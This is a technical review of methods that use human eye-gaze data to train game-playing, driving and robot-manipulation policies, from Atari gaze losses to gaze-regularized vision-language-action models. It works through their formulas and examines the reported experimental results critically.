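Saran, Zhang and colleagues developed the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) after comparing human gaze with the attention of programs trained by reinforcement learning. In each of six Atari games, they took 100 images and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between predicted human gaze and the program's attention. The divergence was always lowest when both came from the same game. For Breakout it was 2.09, compared with 3.80 to 11.13 for programs playing the other games. This is weak evidence of similarity, because the games have different screen layouts. For Phoenix, the divergence was only slightly lower with the Phoenix program (3.55) than with the Ms. Pac-Man program (3.59).

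CGL applies the same measure during training. The last convolutional layer of the cloned policy produces a grid of 21 by 21 cells, and each cell contains one number for every visual feature, or channel. A small filter collapses the channels into a weighted sum, which leaves a single grid $f$. A softmax then turns $f$ into positive weights that add up to one:

$$f'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f_{ij})}{\sum_{k,l}\exp(f_{kl})}$$

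The gaze map $g$ has the same size and also adds up to one. CGL is the KL divergence between the two, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\mathrm{CGL}(g,f') = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}}{f'_{ij}}$$

For each recorded image $s$ and action $a$, the total loss is $-(1-\alpha)\log\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CGL}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between copying the action and matching the gaze.

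Suppose the grid has only four cells, and the demonstrator's gaze is split between two of them as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). If the network spreads its attention evenly, each cell has a weight of 0.25, and the loss is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.25} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.25} \approx 0.78$$

If training shifts the weights to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the loss drops to about 0.23.

CGL indirectly penalises activity in places where the demonstrator did not look, although Saran, Zhang and colleagues write that it doesn't. They wanted to avoid such a penalty because players can remember or peripherally notice things that they don't fixate. In the example, the last two cells add nothing to the sum because their gaze values are zero. But the softmax makes all the cells share a fixed total, so the 20% of the weight in the last two cells is unavailable to the first two. The loss reaches zero only if the network's map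 matches the gaze exactly, with no weight on the unattended cells.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Ignoring the tiny constant, it is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CGL}}{\partial f_{ij}} = f'_{ij} - g_{ij}$$

Where the gaze is zero, the gradient equals $f'_{ij}$, which is always positive, so every training step lowers the activity there unless the action loss counteracts it.

The name "coverage" is still partly justified, because CGL penalizes missed regions more than surplus attention. A network that puts a share $q$ of its weight on unattended cells, and divides the rest in the right proportions, has a loss of $-\log(1-q)$, or about 0.22 when $q$ is 20%. One that concentrates on the first cell and neglects the second, with weights of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), has a loss of 0.79, slightly higher than the loss from spreading attention evenly.

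CGL also doesn't prevent a policy from relying on background details, such as a light on the dashboard, though it discourages this. It constrains only the weighted sum of the channels, so a channel that contributes little to the sum can still carry information about the light, and later layers can amplify a weak signal.

### What CGL added to behavioural cloning

The researchers trained BC policies with and without CGL on recordings from Atari-HEAD. As in AGIL, the gaze predictor used four frames and the policy only one. But a policy trained with CGL never receives the gaze map, so it can't get extra information about movement from the map during play.

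With 15 minutes of recordings per game, CGL raised the score in 19 of 20 games, by an average of 95.1%. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200 points, a gain of 1,100%, although 1,200 points is only about 3% of the human players' average. The averages in the table are recalculated from individual game scores. They exclude games in which only the policy without gaze scored zero, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined.

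| Experiment | Mean gain | Game with the largest gain | Mean without that game | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, 15 minutes | 95% | Montezuma's Revenge (1,100%) | 42% | 47% |
| BC, 300 minutes | 86% | Venture (327%) | 74% | 57% |
| BC, 15 minutes, previous action shown | 571% | Hero (9,051%) | 100% | 49% |
| Cloning without recorded actions, 15 minutes | 161% | Centipede (680%) | 121% | 30% |
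| Cloning without recorded actions, 300 minutes | 344% | Centipede (4,460%) | 101% | 11% |

A median gain of about half is still substantial. Judging by the reported standard errors, the improvement with 15 minutes of data was more than twice its standard error in 12 games. In seven it could easily be due to chance, and in Enduro the score fell from 11.7 to 4.2. These standard errors come from 30 attempts by a trained policy, so they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the network again.

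With 20 times as much data, plain BC did worse in eight of the 20 games. In Alien, its score dropped from 1,575 to 694, while the policy with CGL stayed at about 2,000. The larger dataset pools several players, and any differences in their habits could have confused the plain policy. But a baseline that gets worse with more data is also fairly easy to beat. The researchers also tuned $\alpha$ over seven values. If they chose it by game score, taking the best of seven would have raised CGL's results a little even if gaze were useless.

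To test whether CGL reduces causal confusion, Saran, Zhang and colleagues printed the previous action on the frames, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Plain BC lost an average of 47.8% of its score, and BC with CGL lost 34.0%. More than half of the difference comes from Enduro, where the CGL policy's score rose from 4.2 to 8.3 points. Without Enduro, the average losses are 47% and 41%.

CGL's median advantage over BC was 49% with the printed actions and 47% without them. Printing the actions made this kind of confusion worse, so CGL's advantage should have grown more if it worked mainly by removing that confusion. Hero is an exception, because printing the actions there cut plain BC's score from 13,255 points to 110, while the policy with CGL still scored 10,038.

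### Cloning without recorded actions

Saran, Zhang and colleagues also added CGL to behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which works with recordings that contain images but no actions. The program first plays by itself to learn a model that estimates which action leads from one frame to the next. It then uses this model to estimate the demonstrator's actions and learns to imitate them.

Many of the scores behind CGL's apparently strongest result, a mean gain of 344% with 300 minutes of data, are suspicious. The policy with CGL scored exactly 210 points in all 30 attempts at Ms. Pac-Man, and its score was also the same every time in Alien (140), Name This Game (2,770) and Seaquest (180). A version that used maps of movement instead of gaze had identical scores in all four games. In Freeway, three methods, each trained on two amounts of data, all averaged 21.30 with the same standard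 error of 0.21.

These policies probably ignored the screen and repeated one action, or nearly so, in which case gaze can't have guided them. In Freeway, for example, a policy that always presses "up" will get some chickens across the road whatever the traffic does. The games were not wholly predictable, since another BCO policy's scores in Ms. Pac-Man varied between attempts. Plain BCO scored 60 in Ms. Pac-Man every time, so the reported gain of 250% may come from replacing one trivial policy with another.

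The researchers suggest this is because the program never learned an accurate model for guessing the actions in up to seven games. The improvement in Centipede seems real, with scores that vary and rise from 184 to 8,391. For most of the other games, the BCO results provide little evidence about gaze. The researchers also applied CGL to a network that learns a reward, which bears more directly on what gaze reveals about a player's goals.

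### Predicting gaze and action together

A network can also be trained to predict the demonstrator's gaze. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* introduces a version of this called gaze-regularized imitation learning (GRIL). Shared layers process the camera image and feed two outputs, one for the control commands and one for the gaze coordinates. The training loss adds the errors of both. After training, the policy can run without the gaze output.

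Layers trained to locate the demonstrator's gaze are meant to learn features of the objects people look at, which the control output can then use, but training doesn't force it to. In the brake-light example, the shared layers could represent the pedestrian for the gaze output and the dashboard light for the control output, and both errors would be low. CGL at least reduces the activity around the dashboard light. A single pair of coordinates also describes divided attention poorly. If a driver looks back and forth between cars on the left and the right, and the image doesn't show which comes next, the prediction with the lowest expected error may be the empty road between them.

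GRIL was developed for continuous control and applied to drones. The GRIL paper criticises other gaze work for using well-defined tracks or, in Pfeiffer and colleagues' drone racing, for giving the policy a path to follow.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues retested GRIL on their own Atari recordings and found an average gain over BC of 5.2% and a median gain of 1.8%. Joint prediction thus helped little in most games, although GRIL was designed for continuous tasks, not Atari games.

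### Blurring what the driver did and did not look at

Activity in a network's layers is only an indirect sign of what affects its decisions. A more direct test is to change part of the image and measure how much the network's response changes. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a training loss in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*.

Biswas and colleagues started with an existing driving policy called Learning by Cheating (LBC). Its makers trained a teacher network with access to a perfect map of the simulated surroundings, then trained a second network to drive like the teacher using only camera images. The second network sometimes failed to stop at red lights or to restart at green ones, and sometimes set off at red because the oncoming traffic had started to move. In one scene, Biswas and colleagues blurred different parts of the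 image in turn and found that blurring the base of the traffic light changed the network's output most, although the lamp at the top is the part that shows whether to stop.

To correct this, the researchers recorded about 70 minutes of driving by seven people in a virtual-reality version of CARLA. They removed the saccades and combined up to 15 seconds of fixations into each attention map. They then made two altered copies of every training image $x$. In $x_{bg}$, they blurred the background, meaning everything the driver had not looked at, and in $x_{gaze}$ they blurred the places where the driver had looked. If $d$ is the distance between the network's internal features for two images, the loss is

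$$\mathcal{L}_{triplet} = \max\big(d(x, x_{bg}) - d(x, x_{gaze}) + m,\; 0\big)$$

The margin $m$ is a fixed positive number. Suppose it is 1, and blurring the background changes the features by 3 while blurring the traffic light changes them by 1. The loss is then 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. If training reverses the two distances, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and the loss is zero.

The loss only requires the background to matter less, by the margin, than the places the driver looked at. Biswas and colleagues make the stronger argument that it makes the policy independent of whatever the driver did not look at. In the example, the loss is already zero even though blurring the background still changes the features by 1. The weaker requirement may be an advantage, because drivers do use peripheral vision, which the researchers acknowledge their method doesn't account for. They also point out that blurring produces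 images unlike any the network normally receives, and that some causes, such as the lighting, don't belong to any particular group of pixels.

Unlike CGL, the loss doesn't need a convolutional layer. A policy that receives a list of objects rather than an image could also use it, if one deleted objects from the list instead of blurring them.

The researchers used the loss to fine-tune the LBC policy and tested the results on 36 simulated routes. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, so the maximum is 100. The last column gives the overlap between the regions that affected the network's output and the regions human drivers looked at, as a share of their combined area.

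| Fine-tuning data | Training losses | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LBC) | – | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives | Gaze only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives | Control and gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and automated drives | Control only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and automated drives | Control and gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Automated drives with synthetic gaze | Control and gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

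The cleanest comparison is between the two policies trained on the mixture of human and automated drives. Adding the gaze loss raised the score by 23%, from 7.81 to 9.61. Both scores are very low, and Biswas and colleagues report a single figure for each policy, with no measure of variation between training runs.

Human-like attention is not enough for good driving. The policy whose attention overlapped most with people's had the worst driving score. The researchers suggest that this policy forgot much of its original training because the set of human drives was so small.

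The synthetic gaze came from a short program that picks an object in the scene, usually the highest on a fixed list that starts with the car in front, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. It holds the gaze there for a while, then picks again. The policy trained with this gaze achieved the highest driving score, even though its attention overlapped with human gaze no more than the original policy's did. The comparison is imperfect because the driving data also differed, and the researchers did not test the same data without the gaze loss. Still, a hand-written list of important objects seems to have been about as useful as seven people's eye movements, although it contains only general knowledge about driving and nothing about what a particular driver wanted.

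The training setup also gave the policy little opportunity to learn reward information. LBC's automated teacher supplied the control targets during fine-tuning, so the policy was not copying the people whose gaze it was trained on.

### GABRIL's squared-error loss

Banayeeanzade and colleagues returned to the activity of the last convolutional layer for GABRIL, but compared it with gaze in a different way. Let $\psi(o)$ be the features that the layer computes from an image $o$. A fixed calculation, $\phi$, turns these features into a map. It takes the absolute value of every activation, averages over the channels, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The gaze loss is the mean squared difference between this map and the gaze mask $g_i$, over $N$ images of $M$ pixels each:

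$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\big\|_F^2$$

Squared error penalizes activity in an unattended place directly, and as much as an equally large error in an attended place. The next table applies both measures to the earlier four-cell example, where gaze is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0).

| The network's map | CGL | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.083 |
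| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.039 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.010 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

CGL penalises a network that misses the second place the person looked at as heavily as one with no focus at all. GABRIL's squared error penalises that miss less than half as heavily as having no focus, so it is more tolerant of a network that finds only the most important object. This could matter in a game where the player watches several enemies.

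In practice, the difference may be larger than it appears in the table. GABRIL's gaze masks are wide and scaled to a maximum of 1, while the softmax makes the values in the network's map add up to 1 before the map is enlarged. The two maps therefore cannot normally match, and the network gets closest by putting its weight on the brightest part of the mask.

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving. The squared difference between two maps with values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so in the driving experiments the gaze term adds at most 0.0001 to the loss. It is a little surprising that such a small term would have any effect, although this depends on how small the action loss becomes.

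#### The robustness proof

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support GABRIL with a short proof that gaze can make a policy immune to causal confusion. They divide everything that affects the image into causal factors $s$, such as the traffic light, and confounders $t$, such as the brake light on the dashboard. The notation $\mathrm{do}(s,t)$ means that somebody sets these factors by intervening. A policy is robust if changing the confounders in this way never changes the distribution of its actions:

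$$P(\pi(o)\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(\pi(o)\mid \mathrm{do}(s,t'))$$

The proof assumes that the expert's gaze ignores confounders, so that $P(g\mid\mathrm{do}(s,t)) = P(g\mid\mathrm{do}(s,t'))$. It also assumes that the network reproduces the gaze perfectly, $g = \phi(\psi(o))$, through an invertible function $\phi$, so the features can be recovered from the gaze map.

The policy chooses its action from the features, so $\pi(o) = f(\psi(o))$ for some function $f$. If $\phi$ is invertible, then $\psi(o) = \phi^{-1}(g)$, and therefore

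$$\pi(o) = f(\phi^{-1}(g))$$

The action now depends only on the gaze map. By assumption, switching on the dashboard light does not affect the gaze map, so it cannot affect the action.

The algebra is correct, but the result is too strong to be useful. A policy that depends only on the gaze map is perfectly robust against the brake light, but it may also be unable to obey a traffic light. A driver waiting at a junction looks at the traffic light whether it is red or green, and if the two gaze maps are the same, the policy has to do the same thing in both cases.

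Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that a policy which always takes the same action is robust by their definition, and that features containing only gaze information would lead to bad actions. They conclude that $\phi$ will not be invertible in practice, and deliberately use one that isn't. For example, suppose one channel responds to red lights and another to green ones. Activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both average 2, so they produce the same attention map, but the policy can still tell the colours apart.

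However, a third channel could respond to the dashboard light in the same way. The proof does not rule this out once $\phi$ is no longer invertible, so GABRIL has no guarantee of robustness. Like the other methods in this family, it is then based on the intuition that a network that is more active where experts look will probably rely less on everything else. Evidence for this intuition has to come from experiments.

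The researchers mention that experts may get distracted and that GABRIL does not address the copycat problem, in which a policy infers the previous action from a sequence of frames and repeats it. A car that has been standing still for several frames will usually stand still in the next one, so "keep waiting" is a very accurate prediction until the light turns green. The misleading cue is the lack of movement over time, which can be present exactly where the driver is looking.

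#### GABRIL in driving and with less gaze data

In CARLA, GABRIL improved on BC's driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. It did better than the other gaze methods tested, including the contrastive loss of Biswas and colleagues, and trained much faster than that loss, which has to process the altered copies of each image. If gaze helped mainly by stopping the network from relying on incidental scenery, the gain might be clearly larger under new conditions, but new weather is a mild test of this. The researchers trained only one policy per method and tested it on 40 sampled routes, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

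On Atari, GABRIL's average gain over BC was 13%, with eight policies trained per game and method. Its policies for Seaquest and Demon Attack still performed reasonably well when trained with only 20% of the gaze data. A practical advantage of a gaze loss is that researchers can apply it to the recordings that have gaze and train on the rest in the ordinary way, so they could add a few eye-tracked sessions to a large existing dataset.

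### Gaze guidance when the reward is known

A gaze loss can also speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from an explicit reward. *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated car 100 points for reaching its goal, took away 100 for a collision and added penalties for standing still. Because the reward already defined the goal, gaze could add no information about it, which makes reinforcement learning a useful test of what else gaze contributes.

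The researchers recorded 20 people driving in virtual reality for a total of 600 minutes and trained a gaze predictor on the recordings. The car's policy has a self-attention layer that assigns a weight to each region of the image. For the first 500 training steps, a KL loss pulled these weights towards the predicted gaze map. After that, the weights could diverge from the map.

In towns not used in training, the car with gaze guidance succeeded in 62% of attempts to follow another car and 65% of left turns, compared with 18% and 33% without guidance. A policy that first learned to copy the human drivers' actions and then continued with reinforcement learning reached 46% and 23%. The results varied widely between the five training runs, but they suggest that people's gaze was a better starting point than their actions.

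Zhuang and colleagues also tested four situations in which parked or passing vehicles hide a pedestrian or another car. They replaced the human gaze maps with either random maps or class activation maps, which use a network's own features to show which parts of an image influenced its output. The success rates below are averages over the four situations.

| Guidance in early training | Average success rate |
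|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 75% |
| Class activation maps | 72% |
| None | 56% |
| Random maps | 51% |

Random maps were no better than no guidance, so the benefit doesn't come from simply adding a training signal. But class activation maps, which are made without human gaze, did almost as well as gaze-based maps, and the gap was small relative to the variation in results. Human gaze has a practical advantage, because calculating the class activation maps roughly doubled the training time. The experiment is good evidence that a gaze loss can help a great deal by selecting features, even when the learner already has access to the reward.

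### Gaze in a policy made of rules

All of these losses act on a neural network's internal features, which are hard to interpret. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* instead applies gaze to statements about the objects in a game. Its method, GRAIL, uses a network to estimate from the frame the probability of each statement in a list, such as "the player is close to the enemy". A set of logical rules then derives an action from these statements. The researchers wrote the rules by hand for each game, and training adjusts only each rule's weight.

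Gaze changes the probabilities before they reach the rules. The program adds up the part of the gaze map that falls on each object, which gives a gaze share between 0 and 1. For a statement about several objects with shares $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it calculates a combined score and multiplies the statement's probability $v$ by it:

$$v' = v\,\Big[1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-s_j)\Big]$$

Suppose the statement that the player's submarine is close to an enemy has a probability of 0.9. If the submarine has 20% of the gaze and the enemy has 50%, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and multiplying by it lowers the probability to 0.54. For an equally close enemy with only 1% of the gaze, the probability drops to 0.19. The rules will then mostly respond to the enemy that people would look at.

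The gaze map sums to one, so if a player divides attention equally among five objects, each has a share of at most 0.2. A statement about any one of them then loses at least 80% of its probability, even if it is certainly true. This side effect is worst in crowded scenes, where the player has the most to keep track of.

The paper treats gaze as privileged information, and recorded gaze is absent at run time. However, the paper also places GRAIL among the methods that infer the missing information at run time, and GRAIL's reasoning step uses probabilities adjusted by a gaze predictor. The trained policy evidently still needs a gaze map, though not an eye tracker. Errors in gaze prediction could therefore affect it, as they could AGIL, but would not affect a policy trained with CGL or GABRIL.

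The researchers trained GRAIL on one Atari-HEAD player's recordings of three games and compared it with the same system without gaze. In Asterix, the average score over 50 attempts was 6,308 with gaze and 2,519 without. The averages were 30.0 and 24.6 in Freeway, and 502 and 454 in Seaquest. The Seaquest difference is small enough to be due to chance if the reported spreads are standard deviations. Plain BC scored 306 in Asterix and 139 in Seaquest, so much of the improvement over BC came from the rules and the ready-made list of objects. In Freeway, BC scored 29.7, so the rules lowered the score and gaze only brought it back to about BC's level.

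In Asterix, the rule-based policy trained without gaze got worse as the researchers added recordings. They believe that their rules did not quite fit the way the person played, so training increasingly picked up coincidences in the data. With gaze, this did not happen, and GRAIL trained on a tenth of the recordings beat the version without gaze trained on all of them. The rules already contained the researchers' knowledge of how to play, so gaze only had to indicate which objects the rules should apply to, not what the player was trying to do.

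## Robot manipulation policies trained with operator gaze

A robot's success often depends on a tiny part of the image, such as the button on a rice cooker or the hole in a paper roll. To help policies deal with this, researchers have used operator gaze to sharpen the image near the gaze point, split demonstrations into steps at gaze shifts, train a VLA model's attention to match a gaze map, or mark the gaze point on the image. In nearly all of these experiments, the instruction or the task fixes the goal, so they mainly test whether gaze helps a policy find the right part of the image.

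### High resolution near the gaze point

The earliest of these methods imitate the fovea. According to *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), Kim and colleagues trained a gaze predictor on an operator's eye movements, cropped the image around the predicted point and gave the crop to the policy, so objects outside the crop could not mislead the robot. In a later version, the robot switched from a coarse view of the whole scene to a sharp crop for actions that needed precision.

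Chuang and colleagues keep the whole scene but vary the level of detail. Their policy uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and relates every token to every other. An even grid of 16 by 16 pixel patches produces 324 tokens. The foveated version produces only 20 because it uses small patches at the gaze point and larger ones around it. It then shrinks the larger patches to the size of the small ones, so a patch 64 pixels wide would lose 15 of every 16 pixels.

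Foveation reduced the transformer's computation by 94%. With batches of 64 images, training ran about seven times as fast and the policy calculated its movements about three times as fast. A comparison policy with 20 equal patches of 64 by 64 pixels was just as fast, so the saving comes from using fewer patches. Gaze can only improve accuracy, by putting the few sharp patches in the right place.

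The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks for two robot arms, such as threading a needle, with 100 demonstrations of each task from one operator. They compared two ways of predicting gaze. In one, a separate network finds the gaze point in a shrunken copy of the whole image. In the other, the policy predicts its next gaze point along with its next movements, as if the eye were another joint. (A robot can also learn where to look by trial and error, without human gaze, as in *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026).)

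The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. The distractors were small objects that the policy had not seen in training. In the pretrained versions, the transformer had first learned to fill in missing patches in 60,000 photographs.

| Policy | Familiar scene | With distractors | Familiar scene, pretrained | With distractors, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 equal patches | 45.5% | 30.0% | 69.5% | 45.3% |
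| 20 equal patches | 52.2% | 37.3% | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| 20 foveated patches, gaze predicted with movements | 51.0% | 48.0% | 62.7% | 50.2% |
| 20 foveated patches, separate gaze predictor | 67.7% | 49.0% | 73.8% | 50.5% |

With the same number of patches, the foveated policy with a separate predictor beat the even grid by 7.5 to 15.5 points. This suggests that the sharp patches were in useful places, but the foveated policies also receive the predicted gaze point as coordinates, alongside the robot's joint angles. Those coordinates indicate roughly where the target is and might have helped a policy with ordinary patches too, which the researchers did not test.

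The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from ten stages of training, with 50 attempts at each stage. If a policy's true success rate were 60% at every stage, its best result would be expected to reach about 70% by chance. This affects all four policies, so it matters more for the absolute figures than for the comparison.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that foveation makes a policy more robust to distractors, but the averages only partly support this. When distractors were added, the pretrained policy with 324 patches lost 24 points, and the pretrained foveated policy with a separate gaze predictor lost 23. The researchers point out that a distractor can pull the predicted gaze away from the target, which puts the sharp patches on the wrong object. The pretrained policy that predicted gaze together with its movements lost only 12.5 points.

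That policy, however, struggled in a task where the robot had to shift its gaze from a package to a small hook at the edge of the view. The hook lay in the large, shrunken patches, so the policy could barely see it. It succeeded in 30% of attempts after pretraining, compared with 57% for the policy with a separate predictor, which doesn't rely on the foveated image to find the next gaze point.

On a real robot, foveation reduced computation but did not clearly raise the success rate. The foveated policy dropped a ball through a toy hoop in 62% of attempts, compared with 64% for the policy with 324 patches, and inserted a toothbrush into a small hole in 18%, compared with 24%. With distractors, the foveated policy succeeded in 56% of ball attempts and 14% of toothbrush attempts, compared with 48% and 18% for the 324-patch policy. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so all four differences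 could be due to chance.

Reducing peripheral detail can also lower performance. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* reports that a VLA model's success rate on a set of simulated tasks fell from 85.9% to 78.5% when its input images were sharp only near the predicted gaze point. The researchers suspect that the policy needed peripheral cues such as the shape of the table. The model's image encoder had also learned from ordinary images, whereas Chuang and colleagues pretrained theirs on foveated ones.

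### Cutting demonstrations where gaze shifts

An image cropped around the gaze point still changes when the object moves. A cup at the far end of the table, for example, looks smaller and shows a different side to the camera. GazeBot, introduced in *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (Takizawa, Karino and colleagues, 2025), therefore crops in three dimensions. It uses stereo depth to convert the predicted gaze point into a position in space, and the policy receives only the surface points inside a 20 cm cube around that position.

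GazeBot also uses gaze to divide each demonstration into steps that the robot can reuse elsewhere on the table. An operator who puts a pen in a cup looks at the pen and then at the cup, so the shift of gaze separates picking from placing. GazeBot then splits each step into a reach and a precise action. To find the boundary between them, the researchers train a BC policy that receives only the contents of the cube. This policy predicts the operator's movements badly while the robot's hand is outside the cube and better once it is inside.

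The program places the boundary, called the bottleneck, where the prediction error crosses its median for that step. This rule is rough because, if the error falls steadily, the boundary lands near the middle of the step no matter when the hand arrived.

When the robot acts, it calculates the pose its hand should have at the bottleneck, $p_b$, as an offset from the gaze point:

$$p_b = p_{\text{gaze}} + f(g)$$

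Here $g$ is the set of surface points in the cube and $f$ is a trained network. If the cup stands 30 cm further left than in any demonstration, the gaze point also moves 30 cm left, while the contents of the cube stay much the same. The offset $f(g)$ therefore barely changes, and the target pose moves 30 cm left without the network having to extrapolate. The arm follows a smooth curve to this pose, and a transformer then controls the precise action using only the contents of the cube.

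The researchers collected 100 to 110 demonstrations for each of three tasks, with the objects in a restricted area. They tested the policies both inside that area and in new conditions, with objects outside it or the arms starting from unfamiliar poses. The baselines were ACT, a widely used policy that doesn't use gaze, and DAA, the policy Kim and colleagues trained on gaze-centred crops for their dual-arm dataset. The table shows the rate of complete success in familiar conditions, then in new ones.

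| Policy | Pen into cup | Cap off bottle | Box onto box (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GazeBot | 75% → 83% | 83% → 75% | 100% → 75% |
| GazeBot with flat image crops | 75% → 42% | 67% → 42% | 65% → 40% |
| GazeBot without the offset formula | 50% → 17% | 67% → 42% | 95% → 35% |
| GazeBot with arm and gaze positions as extra inputs | 67% → 0% | 50% → 33% | 80% → 10% |
| DAA | 50% → 0% | 67% → 8% | 60% → 0% |
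| ACT | 67% → 0% | 75% → 25% | 80% → 15% |

Each condition had only 12 trials on the real robot and 20 in simulation, but the difference with the pen, ten successes against none, is far larger than chance would produce.

Using gaze was not enough to make a policy generalise. DAA also uses gaze but did no better than ACT in new conditions, and the altered versions of GazeBot lost much of their ability to generalise even though they kept the gaze predictor. The full version succeeds because it uses the gaze point as the origin of its coordinates, so a movement learned in one place still applies in another. A program that reliably located pens and cups in three dimensions might provide an equally good origin, but Takizawa and colleagues did not test one. They also did not try cutting the demonstrations at another event, such as the closing of the gripper, so it is unclear how much the gaze shifts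 themselves contribute.

A gaze shift indicates something about the operator's plan because it marks where one subgoal ends and the next begins. In these tasks, however, the completed recording shows the same subgoals, because the gripper closes on the pen and later opens over the cup. Gaze makes the boundary easier for a program to find. It might reveal more in a task where the hand's movements separate the steps less clearly, though GazeBot assumes exactly one bottleneck per step. The researchers also acknowledge that the robot has trouble aiming its gaze at very small targets, such as a needle in mid-air, or at partly hidden objects.

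### Training a VLA model's attention on gaze

Foveated patches are inconvenient for VLA models because these models were pretrained on ordinary images. An attention loss changes how the model processes images without altering them.

A VLA model represents both the words of the instruction and the patches of the image as tokens. Attention determines how much one token draws on another, by comparing a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second. For the gaze loss, researchers combine the words of the instruction into one query, $q$, and compare it with the keys of all the patches, $K$:

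$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of each vector, and $S_j$ is the share of attention that the instruction directs to patch $j$. If $G_j$ is the share of the operator's gaze on the same patch, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The sum is the KL divergence that CGL uses in Atari games, but here the attention map depends on the instruction, so it can change even when the image stays the same.

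#### The version with synthetic gaze

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026), which shares two authors with GazeAct, first described this loss. It applied the loss to the last layer of π0, a VLA model, using synthetic maps from a gaze predictor. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks, the average success rate over three training runs rose from 82.0% to 90.8%.

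The loss evidently changed the model's attention. The ten patches with the most attention contained 19% of the predicted gaze without the loss and 51% with it. In one part of LIBERO, applying the loss to the last layer alone gave a success rate of 95.5%, compared with 87% when it was applied to the average attention of all layers and 85.9% without gaze.

The gains were very uneven across that part of LIBERO, which consists of picking up a bowl from ten different places. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70% to 100% when it was on a cabinet. These two cases account for about 8 of the 9.6 points of average improvement. Success fell from 100% to 91% when the bowl was on a box of cookies, and from 80% to 73% when it was in a drawer. The training loss seems to have corrected a few specific failures rather than improved the policy's vision in general.

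The advantage remained when the researchers changed the lighting (89.1% against 77.2%) or replaced words in the instruction, such as "grab" for "pick" (89.9% against 79.1%). On a real robot, the gains were 8 to 12 points across three tasks after 40,000 training steps.

#### GazeAct's results with operator gaze

GazeAct replaces the synthetic maps with the operators' recorded gaze. Pani and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to π0, with and without the loss, each time for 40,000 steps on the same demonstrations. They tested each policy 100 times on each of 18 real tasks. Half of the rollouts used the familiar set-up, and in the other half they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors.

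The mean success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Placing a cup on a plate improved the most, from 39% to 64%, followed by opening a rice cooker, from 55% to 71%. Hitting a nail with a hammer improved only from 62% to 65%. In a simple two-proportion test, about seven of the 18 gains are individually statistically significant. But the rate rose in all 18 tasks, which would be very unlikely if the loss had no effect. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between rollouts but not between training runs.

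The loss improved the policy by 11.0 points in the familiar set-up (66.8% against 55.8%) and by 10.0 points in the altered scenes (50.3% against 40.3%), so it did not clearly make the policy more robust. If gaze helped mainly by reducing causal confusion, the gain should have been larger in the altered scenes. The result fits better with the policy becoming better at finding small objects and contact points, which matters in both conditions.

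The loss also raised the average success rate of another VLA model, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% over six tasks. On the LIBERO tasks with the bowl, where the gaze came from people watching the demonstrations, the rate rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. The March experiments used the same tasks and number of training steps, but their baseline without gaze already reached 85.9%. The different baselines make the two gains hard to compare, and gaze made less difference than whatever else changed between the set-ups.

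### How much weight to give the gaze loss

Both projects tried the same three values of $\lambda$. The table shows mean success rates on six of the GazeAct tasks and on LIBERO.

| Weight $\lambda$ | GazeAct, operator gaze | LIBERO, synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

Increasing the weight tenfold from its best value removes the whole benefit, and the largest weight ruins the policy. If all of the gaze is on one of 256 patches and the model spreads its attention evenly, the KL divergence is $\log 256 \approx 5.5$. A weight of 0.001 then adds about 0.0055 to the loss, while a weight of 10 adds about 55.

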